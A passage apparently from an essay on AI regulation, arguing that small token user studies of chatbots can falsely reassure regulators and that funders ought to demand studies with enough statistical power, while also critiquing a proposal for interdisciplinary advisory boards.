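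A token study can be worse than no study, because a regulator may stop asking questions once a company has run a poor test of its chatbot and found no harm. If the company had never tested the chatbot with users, the regulator would know that something was missing. A test with 50 people would usually miss anything but a very large effect, so the company would probably get a reassuring result whether or not the chatbot was harmful.

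Bo and colleagues also want to require expert panels and advisory boards to include people from different disciplines and with different methods. This carries the same danger, because a board could comply by appointing one sociologist and ignoring her, just as a developer could comply with a research mandate by running one bad study. This isn't a decisive objection to either requirement, but both need to specify more than an appointment or a study.

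For research, a funder could ask a team what result would change its plans, and whether its study is large and long enough to detect that result. A developer running a ten-minute study with 50 participants couldn't give a convincing answer. A team with a good reason to rely on simulation could explain how it had checked the simulation against real people, and continue without recruiting more participants. The funder would also have to pay for a study that could answer the question. It would probably learn more by spending $300,000 on one careful study than by requiring 100 teams to spend $3,000 each on token studies.
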